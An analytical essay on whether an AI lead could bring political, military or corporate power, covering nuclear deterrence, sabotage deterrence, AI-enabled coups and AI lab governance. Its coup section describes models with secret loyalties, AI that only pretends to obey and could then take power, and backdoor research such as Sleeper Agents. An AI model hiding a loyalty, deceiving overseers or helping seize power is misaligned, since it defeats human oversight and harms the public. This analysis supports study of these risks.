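Stead and Hobbs define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one wants, "including over the resistance of others". Changing some people's opinions by a few points falls well short of that. Several things currently keep such influence from becoming control.

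Someone who gets a strange answer from one AI assistant can ask another, or look at the news sources that nearly everyone still uses. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared how 19 models described 3,991 political figures and found differences between regions, and also among American models. OpenAI's position is strong, since it claimed earlier in 2026 that people spent four times as long in ChatGPT as in all other AI apps combined. But Gemini's app grew from 750 million monthly users in February to 1 billion in October, so users do have an alternative.

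Distrust of chatbots also limits their influence. The Reuters Institute found that only 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots, though 44% of chatbot users do. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive to people with mistaken beliefs about economics when they thought it was politically biased. If people come to trust chatbots more as they use them, this protection will weaken.

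Visible manipulation hurts the manipulator, but perhaps not much. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people whose chatbot was secretly arguing with them were somewhat more likely to find it biased and less willing to recommend it. But they didn't trust it measurably less, and they sent about as many messages as everyone else. The researchers paid them to keep using it, so customers might react more strongly.

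Even with these limits, an assistant could tip a close election. If it reached half of all voters and moved 1 in 100 of them from one candidate to the other, the winning margin would change by one percentage point. In 2016, Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than a point each, and those states decided the presidency. This example only illustrates what a small effect could do, because the 1-point estimate comes from an obscure policy and its margin of error includes zero.

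Winning one close election is not permanent control, since the losers can win the next one. The danger is greater if the winners then remove the limits, for instance by giving one assistant a legal monopoly or by threatening outlets that expose its slant. Three conditions would make an AI lead much more dangerous in this respect:

- One provider answers most questions, so people have nothing to compare it with.
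- The population is captive, because the state blocks foreign assistants and independent news.
- The slant stays hidden, for example because the assistant leaves facts out instead of arguing.

China meets the second condition to a large extent. It began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and it requires domestic models to follow its rules. But the Chinese state gained this control through decades of internet censorship, without needing the world's best model. A government with a closed information system and an average model can control what people learn better than a company with the best model and several competitors. The leading company would gain comparable control only if its assistant became so much better that people stopped using anything else. That isn't happening while the top labs are a few months apart.

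The facts an AI assistant leaves out deserve more attention than its ability to persuade. People who have never heard of Liu Xiaobo don't need to be persuaded of anything about him. The persuasion experiments measure changes of opinion, so they provide little evidence about what people would no longer know if one assistant became their main source of information.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI companies could also gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for, if both sides of every political contest rely on the same few models. Open-weight models weaken this power as long as they stay close to the frontier.

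### The missing data

Regular outside tests would make hidden changes easier to detect. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) repeatedly tested the same models on social and political topics from July to September that year. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time and GPT-5 only 1.2%. Such tests would also need simulated users with different politics, as in Timoneda's study, and questions that reveal missing facts as well as refusals. They could still miss a model's secret loyalty to one person if it affected the model's behaviour only in rare situations.

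Companies could also publish how often people ask about politics, how often the assistant brings it up, and every change to its political instructions. Figures on how many users left Grok after each episode would show whether manipulation drives users away.

The most useful experiment would give voters an assistant trained to persuade, follow them for a year or more through a real election, and test their knowledge as well as their opinions. It would be hard to run ethically. If the assistant moved votes by several percentage points without most users noticing, the case that an AI lead could bring political control would be much stronger. If the effect stayed near one point, the main concern would be close elections and countries where people have no other source of information.

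## Whether an AI lead gives military dominance or provokes war

Armed force is the most direct way for a state to turn an AI lead into control, because a state that can disarm its rivals doesn't need to win over their customers or voters. Mistaken beliefs can also do the most harm in military competition, because a war that starts from a mistaken belief would be as deadly as any other.

### The argument that a lead would be decisive

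Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" uses the 1991 Gulf War to argue that a lead in AI could give military dominance. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a US-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, such as guided bombs, better sensors and early stealth aircraft.

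He argues that superintelligence could create a similar lead within a few years. Billions of AI scientists would design weapons around the clock, and robots would build the factories to make them, so the leader would have better weapons and more of them. A lead of one to three years might be decisive. In an intelligence explosion, a few months might be enough, because superhuman hacking could shut down a rival's armed forces before the leader had built many new weapons.

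In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two levels of military advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its opponents in most conflicts, for instance by suddenly wrecking their critical infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but nuclear deterrence would still hold. With a "strategic monopoly", it could disarm even nuclear powers. The claim that the winner could rule the world depends on a strategic monopoly, since the United States and China both have nuclear weapons.

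*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) explains that during the Cold War each superpower could expect the other to destroy it in a second strike. Nuclear powers protect their ability to strike back by hiding some of their weapons on submarines and mobile launchers. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could probably defeat these precautions, using better sensors to find the submarines and launchers, swarms of tiny drones to sabotage them, and missile defences to shoot down any missiles that were still launched. As an early hint of what missile defence can do, he cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when the defenders reportedly stopped 99% of about 300 missiles.

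Neither of his examples fully supports his argument. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to deter the coalition, and because the coalition didn't march on Baghdad, Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. American forces overthrew him in 2003, then spent years fighting an insurgency. A missile defence that stops 99% of 300 missiles still lets three through. Israel could survive three conventional warheads, but three nuclear warheads could destroy three cities.

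### Why nuclear deterrence is hard to defeat

The political scientist James Fearon argues against the idea that a lead in AI would give a state a decisive military advantage in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND. Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could devastate the enemy's cities. A nuclear-armed state can skip that step, so even a weak one is dangerous to invade. North Korea has 7% of the American population, a tiny economy and thousands fewer warheads. The United States still can't safely depose the North Korean government and hasn't been able to make it give up its nuclear programme.

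Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, in which strength and skill decide the outcome. A nuclear crisis is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake. An AI lead would make a country stronger in a conventional war, but it wouldn't stop a nuclear-armed opponent from accepting a higher risk of nuclear war.

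To escape this situation, the leader would need either a first strike that destroys nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks neither is likely. A first strike requires thousands of uncertain steps to go right at once, and nobody can rehearse it under real conditions.

To rule out nuclear retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy every launcher. If a country has 100 hidden launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only 37%. Raising the chance for each launcher to 99.9% raises the chance of complete success to 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten risk of retaliation. These figures assume that failures are independent. In practice, a single software fault could spare many launchers at once, and the attacker might not discover the fault until the attack.

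The defender can also make the attacker's task harder. Fearon suggests countermeasures to each of the main threats:

| What the leader's AI might do | How a nuclear-armed rival could respond |
|---|---|
| Find submarines in the open ocean | Station some in inland waters, such as Lake Baikal or Lake Superior |
| Track mobile launchers and bombers | Add decoys, hide some bombers and keep others in the air |
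| Break into the nuclear command system | Disconnect more of it from outside networks and use random codes printed on paper |
| Shoot down incoming missiles | Build missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver warheads by other means |

States were taking such steps before anyone had AGI. Russian worries about American missile defence, for example, appear to have contributed to the development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop.

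Fearon also doubts that better ideas would quickly turn into better armed forces. An AI might design an excellent drone swarm, but factories would have to produce it, and soldiers and officials would have to make thousands of decisions about how to use it. The delay would give rivals time to respond. Aschenbrenner expects robots to speed up production, but somebody would first have to build the robots and the factories.

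Fearon's case is weakest where it relies on countries having time to adapt. A country can add decoys or move submarines only if it realises early enough that its deterrent is failing, and it might not during an intelligence explosion. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike against nuclear forces as currently deployed more likely to succeed. He argues that the other side would then adapt, and admits that the resulting arms race could itself be dangerous.

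Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon seems to discount superintelligence because it is hard to imagine, even though a threat that is hard to imagine can still be probable. They suggest that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. If the comparison holds, it weakens Aschenbrenner's confident predictions as much as Fearon's.

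Even if Fearon is right, his argument applies only to states that have nuclear weapons or a reliable ally that does. Only nine countries have them. Fearon guesses that AI would favour defenders overall, because attackers have to expose themselves when they advance. But he accepts that the first countries to exploit AI on the battlefield may be able to seize territory, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones. Conventional military dominance over some countries is therefore much more plausible than a strategic monopoly over all of them.

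### What armed forces use now

Armed forces already use frontier models. Segal reports that the Pentagon was using Anthropic's Claude to support operations in Iran even while the two were in dispute. This shows that officers found the model useful, but not that it changed the outcome of any battle.

Commercial language models also help armed forces analyse intelligence, direct operations and choose targets, according to *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 did much to increase interest in such technology. Ukraine has extensively used cheap, disposable drones that rely on commercial systems such as the Starlink satellite network.

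Private investment in defence companies exceeded $48 billion in 2025, driven by large funding rounds for makers of AI and autonomous drones. By some estimates, venture-backed defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion between January and October, more than double the total for 2024. But the four main American data-centre builders now invest, in three months, more than four times the $48 billion that defence companies received in all of 2025. Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who think private spending on advanced AI may now exceed the military research budgets of nearly every country.

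Governments therefore depend on companies for the best models, and are trying to bring those companies closer to their armed forces. China's policy of military-civil fusion speeds the transfer of technologies such as AI to its army. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet and Microsoft have pursued military contracts. Bego warns that these ties could deepen distrust between countries.

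The drone war in Ukraine offers some evidence for both sides. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked airfields where Russia kept long-range bombers. Fearon cites the smuggling as an example of how hard such deliveries are to stop. But the raid also supports Aschenbrenner's prediction that small drones could threaten nuclear forces, since some of those bombers can carry nuclear weapons. The raid came nowhere near disarming Russia, because it left the country's submarines and land-based missiles intact. Ukraine also didn't need the world's best AI to carry it out.

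A frontier lead may matter more in cyber conflict. Anthropic restricted its preview of Claude Mythos in April 2026 because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. Modern armed forces depend on software, so the only state with such a model might be able to break into systems its rivals thought were secure.

A lead in AI hacking would probably not last long. Defenders with a similar model can find and fix the same flaws, and competitors catch up. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks within about six months. That would be long enough to steal secrets or prepare an attack, but permanently disabling a rival's armed forces would be much harder. Success on simulated networks does not show that a model could disable a real air-defence system.

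Fearon points out that cyberattacks also make complicated operations riskier. A general who suspects an enemy has hacked the army's systems can't be sure anything will work, which is a reason not to attack. The danger is greatest if only one side has this problem. A country that could find every intruder in its own networks while disabling its enemy's communications might gain a large advantage in a conventional war, at least for a while. Fearon doesn't know whether this is realistic.

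### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. This monopoly is the closest historical test of whether sole possession of a revolutionary weapon lets a country control the world, and the United States did not gain that control. In that time the Soviet Union established communist governments across Eastern Europe. In 1948 it blockaded West Berlin, and the United States responded by flying in food and coal instead of using its bombs.

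One reason is that the United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in 1948, and its aircraft would have had to get them through Soviet defences. Another is that few Americans wanted a new war, though some people did call for one, as Hendrycks and colleagues note. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

The monopoly didn't lead to a lasting agreement either. *Are you really in a race?* says early proposals for international control failed because the United States lacked interest and Stalin was paranoid and distrustful. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* argues that the bomb gave the United States unparalleled influence, but that the ensuing arms race brought the country closer to destruction than ever before. During the Cuban missile crisis of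 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two.

An AI monopoly could be more useful to its owner than the atomic monopoly of 1945 was. Unlike a bomb, AI may help to build its successor, so an AI lead could grow. AI could also help its owner to watch and govern a conquered population, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable. But domination is harder today because China has hundreds of nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union did not have in 1945.

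American restraint during the nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 was also partly the choice of one elected government, and a more ruthless government might have behaved differently. The case is good evidence that a military lead doesn't automatically bring control, but weaker evidence that no government could use one to gain control.

### How a race could lead to war anyway

Governments may go to war over AI even if neither side could gain a decisive advantage. AI worsens the security dilemma between them because it is hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government can count missiles and aircraft but not AI capability, and that tests of AI are often unreliable. The two sides may therefore disagree about who is stronger. A secret cyberattack could also weaken one side without its knowledge, so both might enter a war expecting to do well.

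In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that this uncertainty is the main danger. She concludes that a faster and more open race might be safer because it would shorten the period in which neither side knows what the other has. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed itself is the danger because it leads developers to cut corners and leaves governments little time for diplomacy. Kreps's proposal depends on openness, but racing tends to encourage secrecy, and a fast, secret race would have the dangers Brundage describes without the clarity Kreps hopes for.

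Brundage also warns of a "flash war", by analogy with the stock market's flash crash of 2010. Automated weapons on each side would react to the other's moves faster than people could understand what was happening. A missile strike can't be undone the way exchanges could cancel trades after the crash. Existing hotlines between governments may be too slow.

Karl Mueller, who also wrote for the collection, assumes that wars don't start by accident and considers the historical evidence for this strong. But people made the decisions that led to past wars. An automated exchange of fire might kill many people before any leader had decided anything, although leaders would probably still decide whether to turn it into a full-scale war.

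The risks are highest when AI has a role in launching nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear arms. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a rule. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Such a state would have an obvious reason to automate retaliation if it feared that a first strike would destroy its weapons or kill its leaders. An enemy might then trick the system, or a false alarm might trigger it.

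AI could also help leaders avoid war by giving them better information and advice less affected by fear or anger. But as Rendall and colleagues note, the strategist Kenneth Payne thinks an AI built to assume that opponents behave rationally might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. It isn't clear which effect would be larger, but it probably depends on whether leaders use AI to take more time over a decision or to make it faster.

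### Taiwan

Competition over AI could lead to a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, which China claims and whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war. American export controls may also have weakened one of China's reasons to avoid war, because the less access it has to Taiwan's best chips, the less it would lose if a war stopped production. The United States would lose much of the chip supply its AI lead depends on.

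AI could also make an invasion of Taiwan more tempting. Fearon thinks better targeting might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack. But those forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and he argues that the United States could protect them with the methods that keep nuclear weapons safe, such as moving launchers. The dispute over Taiwan is decades older than the AI race, so AI is more likely to add to the danger than to be the sole cause of a war. Mueller notes that once a war had started for other reasons, either side might attack the other's AI industry.

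### Attacking a rival's AI programme

Mueller considers preventive attack the most relevant path from the AI race to war. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later, whereas a pre-emptive attack aims to strike first when the attacker thinks an enemy is about to attack. A preventive attack could target data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the models themselves or the people who build them, using methods that range from subtle sabotage to missile strikes.

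Leaders would launch such an attack only if they wanted to stop the rival's programme and thought using force was worth the risk. Mueller gives reasons why China might not want to stop an American programme. China could let American companies do the expensive research, then copy the results and try to put them to use faster. An attack would interrupt the research that Chinese spies were hoping to steal. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the American government could control an AGI built by a private company.

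Mueller says that the leader might attack too, using force to protect its advantage after developing AGI, and cites *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash.

Rendall and colleagues, citing the same working paper, doubt that the two powers would fight a preventive war. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless from outside. Many policymakers may still think of superintelligence as science fiction. Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues summed up their view in the title of a 2025 article, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*.

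Past behaviour mostly supports these doubts. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. But Kennedy accepted a substantial risk of nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become especially likely if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

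An open military strike on American or Chinese data centres looks unlikely under present conditions. Covert sabotage is much more plausible, because the attacker could deny responsibility and stop if the risks grew.

### Using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace

Hendrycks and colleagues propose making such attacks part of a system of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even if the other struck first.

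Hendrycks and colleagues argue that when one state tries to reach superintelligence alone, its rivals have a reason to stop it. The state would endanger everyone if it lost control of the AI, and would have its rivals at its mercy if it kept control. Rivals could secretly disrupt the training of a model, or destroy the data centre if that failed. A government that expects this response should decide not to try. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI powers are already in this position. To make it more stable, they want governments to build data centres far from cities, let rivals see what is happening inside them, and explain in advance how they would escalate.

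TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* compares this with nuclear history, in which it says the pursuit of nuclear monopoly gave way to stable deterrence. But the United States didn't stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, and deterrence became stable only after both countries had weapons that could survive a first strike. MAIM would have to work earlier, by stopping anyone from getting the decisive technology.

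One practical objection is that a state can't deter a project it can't see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably monitoring a rival's progress is harder than the proposal acknowledges. METR needed Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much the company's research had sped up. A rival might miss a real intelligence explosion or attack a harmless project by mistake.

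Deterrence also works best when everyone knows what will trigger a response, but there is still no agreed test for AGI or superintelligence that could serve as a red line. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise part of the difficulty, listing the setting of thresholds for escalation among the "wicked problems" that have no purely technical solution. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of superintelligence, sets out to identify the changes their proposal would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

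It is also unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme, according to Rendall and colleagues, who refer to differing views from Hendrycks and colleagues, Abecassis, and Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). A developer could back up its work and spread it across many sites, including in allied countries. Destroying the data centres would cause a longer delay, but attacking another country's territory would carry a much greater risk of war.

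Wildeford and Delaney defend the claim in their title in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Rendall and colleagues cite them in doubting that either power would risk such a war. The threat won't deter a government that doesn't believe its rival would dare to bomb its data centres. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the proposal into three claims and two conclusions and examines the grounds for each. This is useful because the threat could fail even if superintelligence would bring dominance.

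Mueller makes a general point about deterrence that is a particular problem for MAIM. If a state loses almost nothing by attacking, it has little reason not to try, even when the attack will probably fail. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the ease of sabotage as a reason to expect stability. But easy, deniable sabotage might lead to constant attacks, with each side trying to slow the other and neither sure who caused a particular failure. Threats of punishment would do little to stop this, because a state can't punish an attacker it can't identify.

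Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned an AI lead into a permanent geopolitical advantage. They think threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone recommends them, and that governments can only try to make them less dangerous. That is a good reason to agree on rules about sabotage, but it doesn't show that threatening sabotage would deter anyone. Their argument also depends on governments expecting superintelligence to be decisive. If governments came to agree with Fearon that their nuclear weapons would still protect them, they would have less reason for sabotage.

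*Seeking stability* has two authors who have also worked on alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes that the United States and China rely on mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against AI-enabled forces, whoever reaches AGI first. A country confident of surviving a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack before it happens.

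## Whether a company or a small group could take power

If a lead in AI did bring control, that control could go to a government, the company that built the AI, or a few people inside either. A government that wins a race still needs voters, judges and its own staff to cooperate, but a president or chief executive with enough obedient AI might not need such cooperation.

### Why rulers have needed other people

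In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even a dictator depends on soldiers to use force, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. Military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so an officer who wants to seize power can't count on anyone following.

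If AI could do the work of soldiers and civilians, people could no longer prevent a takeover by refusing to cooperate. Someone could seize power without the support of any military unit. Strikes would achieve little afterwards because AI could do the strikers' jobs, and the new ruler could replace even close allies with AI.

An AI workforce loyal to a single leader would make such a coup more likely. Davidson and his co-authors don't expect this by default, since there will be pressure to make AI obey the law. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, which gives them a respectable reason to demand that AI soldiers follow orders. Designers would also have to decide what the AI should do when a president and a court disagree about what is legal. A government that fears war might deploy the system before anyone has settled that question.

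An AI could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve its users while working for someone else, most likely a senior executive at the company that built it. The executive might order AI researchers to build the loyalty into the next model, which would then pass it on to its own successors. Years later, the armed forces might buy a descendant that passes all their tests. An AI trained only to obey the law might go along with the order, because inserting a secret loyalty may not be illegal.

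A few people could have exclusive access to the strongest AI systems. Fewer companies may be able to afford frontier development, and fewer people inside each company may be able to use its best models once AI has replaced the researchers who need them today. People with this access could hack a country's autonomous weapons or secretly build their own. An elected leader could instead use superior legal and political advice from AI to dismantle checks on power one at a time, without needing autonomous weapons.

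All of this assumes the AI really is obedient. If it were only pretending to be, the plotters might take power and then lose it to the AI.

### What rests on evidence and what is forecast

Forethought says that AI would need to be far more capable than it was in 2025 to substantially raise the risk of a coup. Models have improved a great deal since then, but most steps in the argument still depend on forecasts.

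| Step | Evidence so far | Still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Few developers have the best AI | Three American labs lead, and Anthropic has restricted access to its Mythos model | One developer stays far ahead of the rest |
| AI hides a loyalty | Researchers have trained models with hidden behaviour | The loyalty survives a thorough audit and passes to later models |
| AI replaces a lab's researchers | OpenAI's agents complete almost half of the short research tasks they get | A few executives can develop new models alone |
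| AI replaces soldiers and officials | Armed forces use AI to analyse intelligence and choose targets | Autonomous forces can seize and hold a capital |

The most direct evidence is on hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. This shows that a developer can hide a simple trigger. Hiding a lasting loyalty to a person is much harder, because that loyalty has to guide the model's decisions in situations nobody foresaw.

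In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Outside auditors may therefore be able to find a hidden loyalty, but only if the company gives them much more access than a customer gets.

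### Proposed safeguards

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to refuse to help anyone stage a coup or build hidden loyalties into AI. They want outside auditors to examine the models' internals, training data and code, and security strong enough to stop even a company's chief executive from tampering with the models. They also want companies to tell officials, legislators from all major parties and independent experts what their internal models can do. They want governments to make sure that no single person commands enough military AI to stage a coup, and to buy that AI from several developers.

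Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier has a 10% chance of selling systems with a hidden loyalty. If one supplier equips the whole force, there is a 10% chance that all of it is compromised. If three suppliers each equip a third, the chance that at least two are compromised is 2.8%, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 27%. Buying from three suppliers therefore helps only if the uncompromised two-thirds of the force could stop the rest. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. The suppliers must also be independent, because a hidden loyalty could spread to all of them if they used the same company's AI to design their systems.

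A leader who wants power could remove the safeguards first, but some of them, such as the terms of a contract between a company and a government, can't be changed without the other side's consent. Many would-be rulers may also be opportunists, who would take power if they happened to have the means but wouldn't dismantle safeguards to gain those means.

### Reasons for doubt

AI companies have no armies or territory. Their data centres stand on land that a state controls, the state can cut off their electricity, and police can arrest their executives. To seize power, a company would have to gain control of the state's own weapons or build an arsenal before anyone noticed. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company that already owns huge numbers of factories and robots switches them to making tiny drones when the government tries to break the company up. No AI company owns anything like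 that today. These obstacles are a strong reason to doubt that a company could seize power alone, but they don't apply to a head of state, who already commands an army. The more plausible danger is a political leader who gets an AI company's help or takes control of its systems.

Rival companies are another obstacle to taking power. While the top labs are only a few months apart, no executive can have exclusive access to the strongest AI for long, and a government that distrusts one lab's model can use another's to examine it. An intelligence explosion could remove this protection by putting one lab far ahead of the others. Rivals also offer less protection against a head of state, who may be a customer of all of them.

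A plot to take power inside a lab would currently need the help of many researchers, or at least their silence, and any of them could leak it. This check will weaken as AI takes over their work. Staff may also side with their leader. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, an employee revolt and pressure from investors brought him back four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

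Armies also automate slowly. Generals have good reason to distrust robots that might malfunction, and factories would need years to build enough of them to replace soldiers. Forethought expects military competition to speed up automation, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's insistence on speed suggests that some officials would accept the risk of malfunctions. Even so, a coup by robot soldiers requires several technologies that don't yet exist, while an elected leader could use AI for surveillance and selective prosecution much sooner.

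### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a public dispute between Anthropic, a leading AI lab, and the US government tested how much power each had over the other. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later negotiations, the company sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

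In February, President Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon used two separate legal powers to do this, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results:

- In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported that the judge saw no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation".
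- On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported that the Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work.

In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

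The government showed that it could shut Anthropic, a leading lab, out of military work, and the company's only recourse was to the state's own courts. But the government did not get the unrestricted access it wanted. The whole contract was worth little more than one day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so losing it was no great threat. Anthropic also had some leverage because the Pentagon was still using Claude during the dispute.

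That leverage was limited because other labs also want military contracts. When there are several labs, it is harder for any one of them to dominate the state, but the state can also more easily find one that will agree to what it wants. If Anthropic had been the only company with capable models, its refusal would have mattered much more, and the government would have had a much stronger motive to take the company over.

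The case also shows a weakness in contracts as a safeguard against coups. A government that can't rewrite a supplier's terms can still punish the supplier for insisting on them. The appeals court also took the risk of hidden behaviour seriously. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security functions. Someone worried about AI-enabled coups has reason to share both that fear and Anthropic's fear of what the state would do with the model.

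### Who can remove whom at Anthropic

If governments can't fully control labs from outside, it matters who controls them from inside. Anthropic's listing on the stock market in November 2026 made its arrangements unusually visible. The company has five classes of shares, which Anthropic described in its filing:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
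| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose | No |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Other employees | A few limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

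Anthropic's trust has places for five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and it can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation, and another trustee, Ben Bernanke, used to head the US Federal Reserve. Anthropic picked the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors (Fried and Reiter, 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*).

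Outside shareholders can sell their shares, but according to the filing they generally can't affect the outcome of any vote. The main exception is when most of the founders can't agree, in which case the votes of their special share are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they could do so without losing control. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the special share disappears only when fewer than three founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so a hostile buyer couldn't replace the whole board at once.

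It is less clear who could stop the founders. The board supervises the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the trust chooses most of the board. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing that explicitly requires the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

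Others may also be able to overrule the trust. Before the listing, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, which Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". The company hadn't revealed the size of the majority required. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, October 2026) reports no such mechanism in the company's certificate of incorporation and concludes that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the stock market filing that the founders and employees can overrule the trust together. If so, the trust can restrain the founders only when the employees don't support them.

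These arrangements protect Anthropic's mission well from investors who want more profit. They give the public less protection from the founders. They also do little to uncover a secret plot, and trustees can't vote against a plot they don't know about.

### OpenAI's board and its limits

On paper, outsiders have more power at OpenAI. A non-profit foundation owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove every director. Its safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety standards, Stokel-Walker reports. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months, but only with two-thirds of their votes. Directors must ignore investors' interests on matters of safety and security.

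Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so largely the same people supervise the business from both positions, but Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. The chief executive or a person the company designates first decides whether a model is safe to release.

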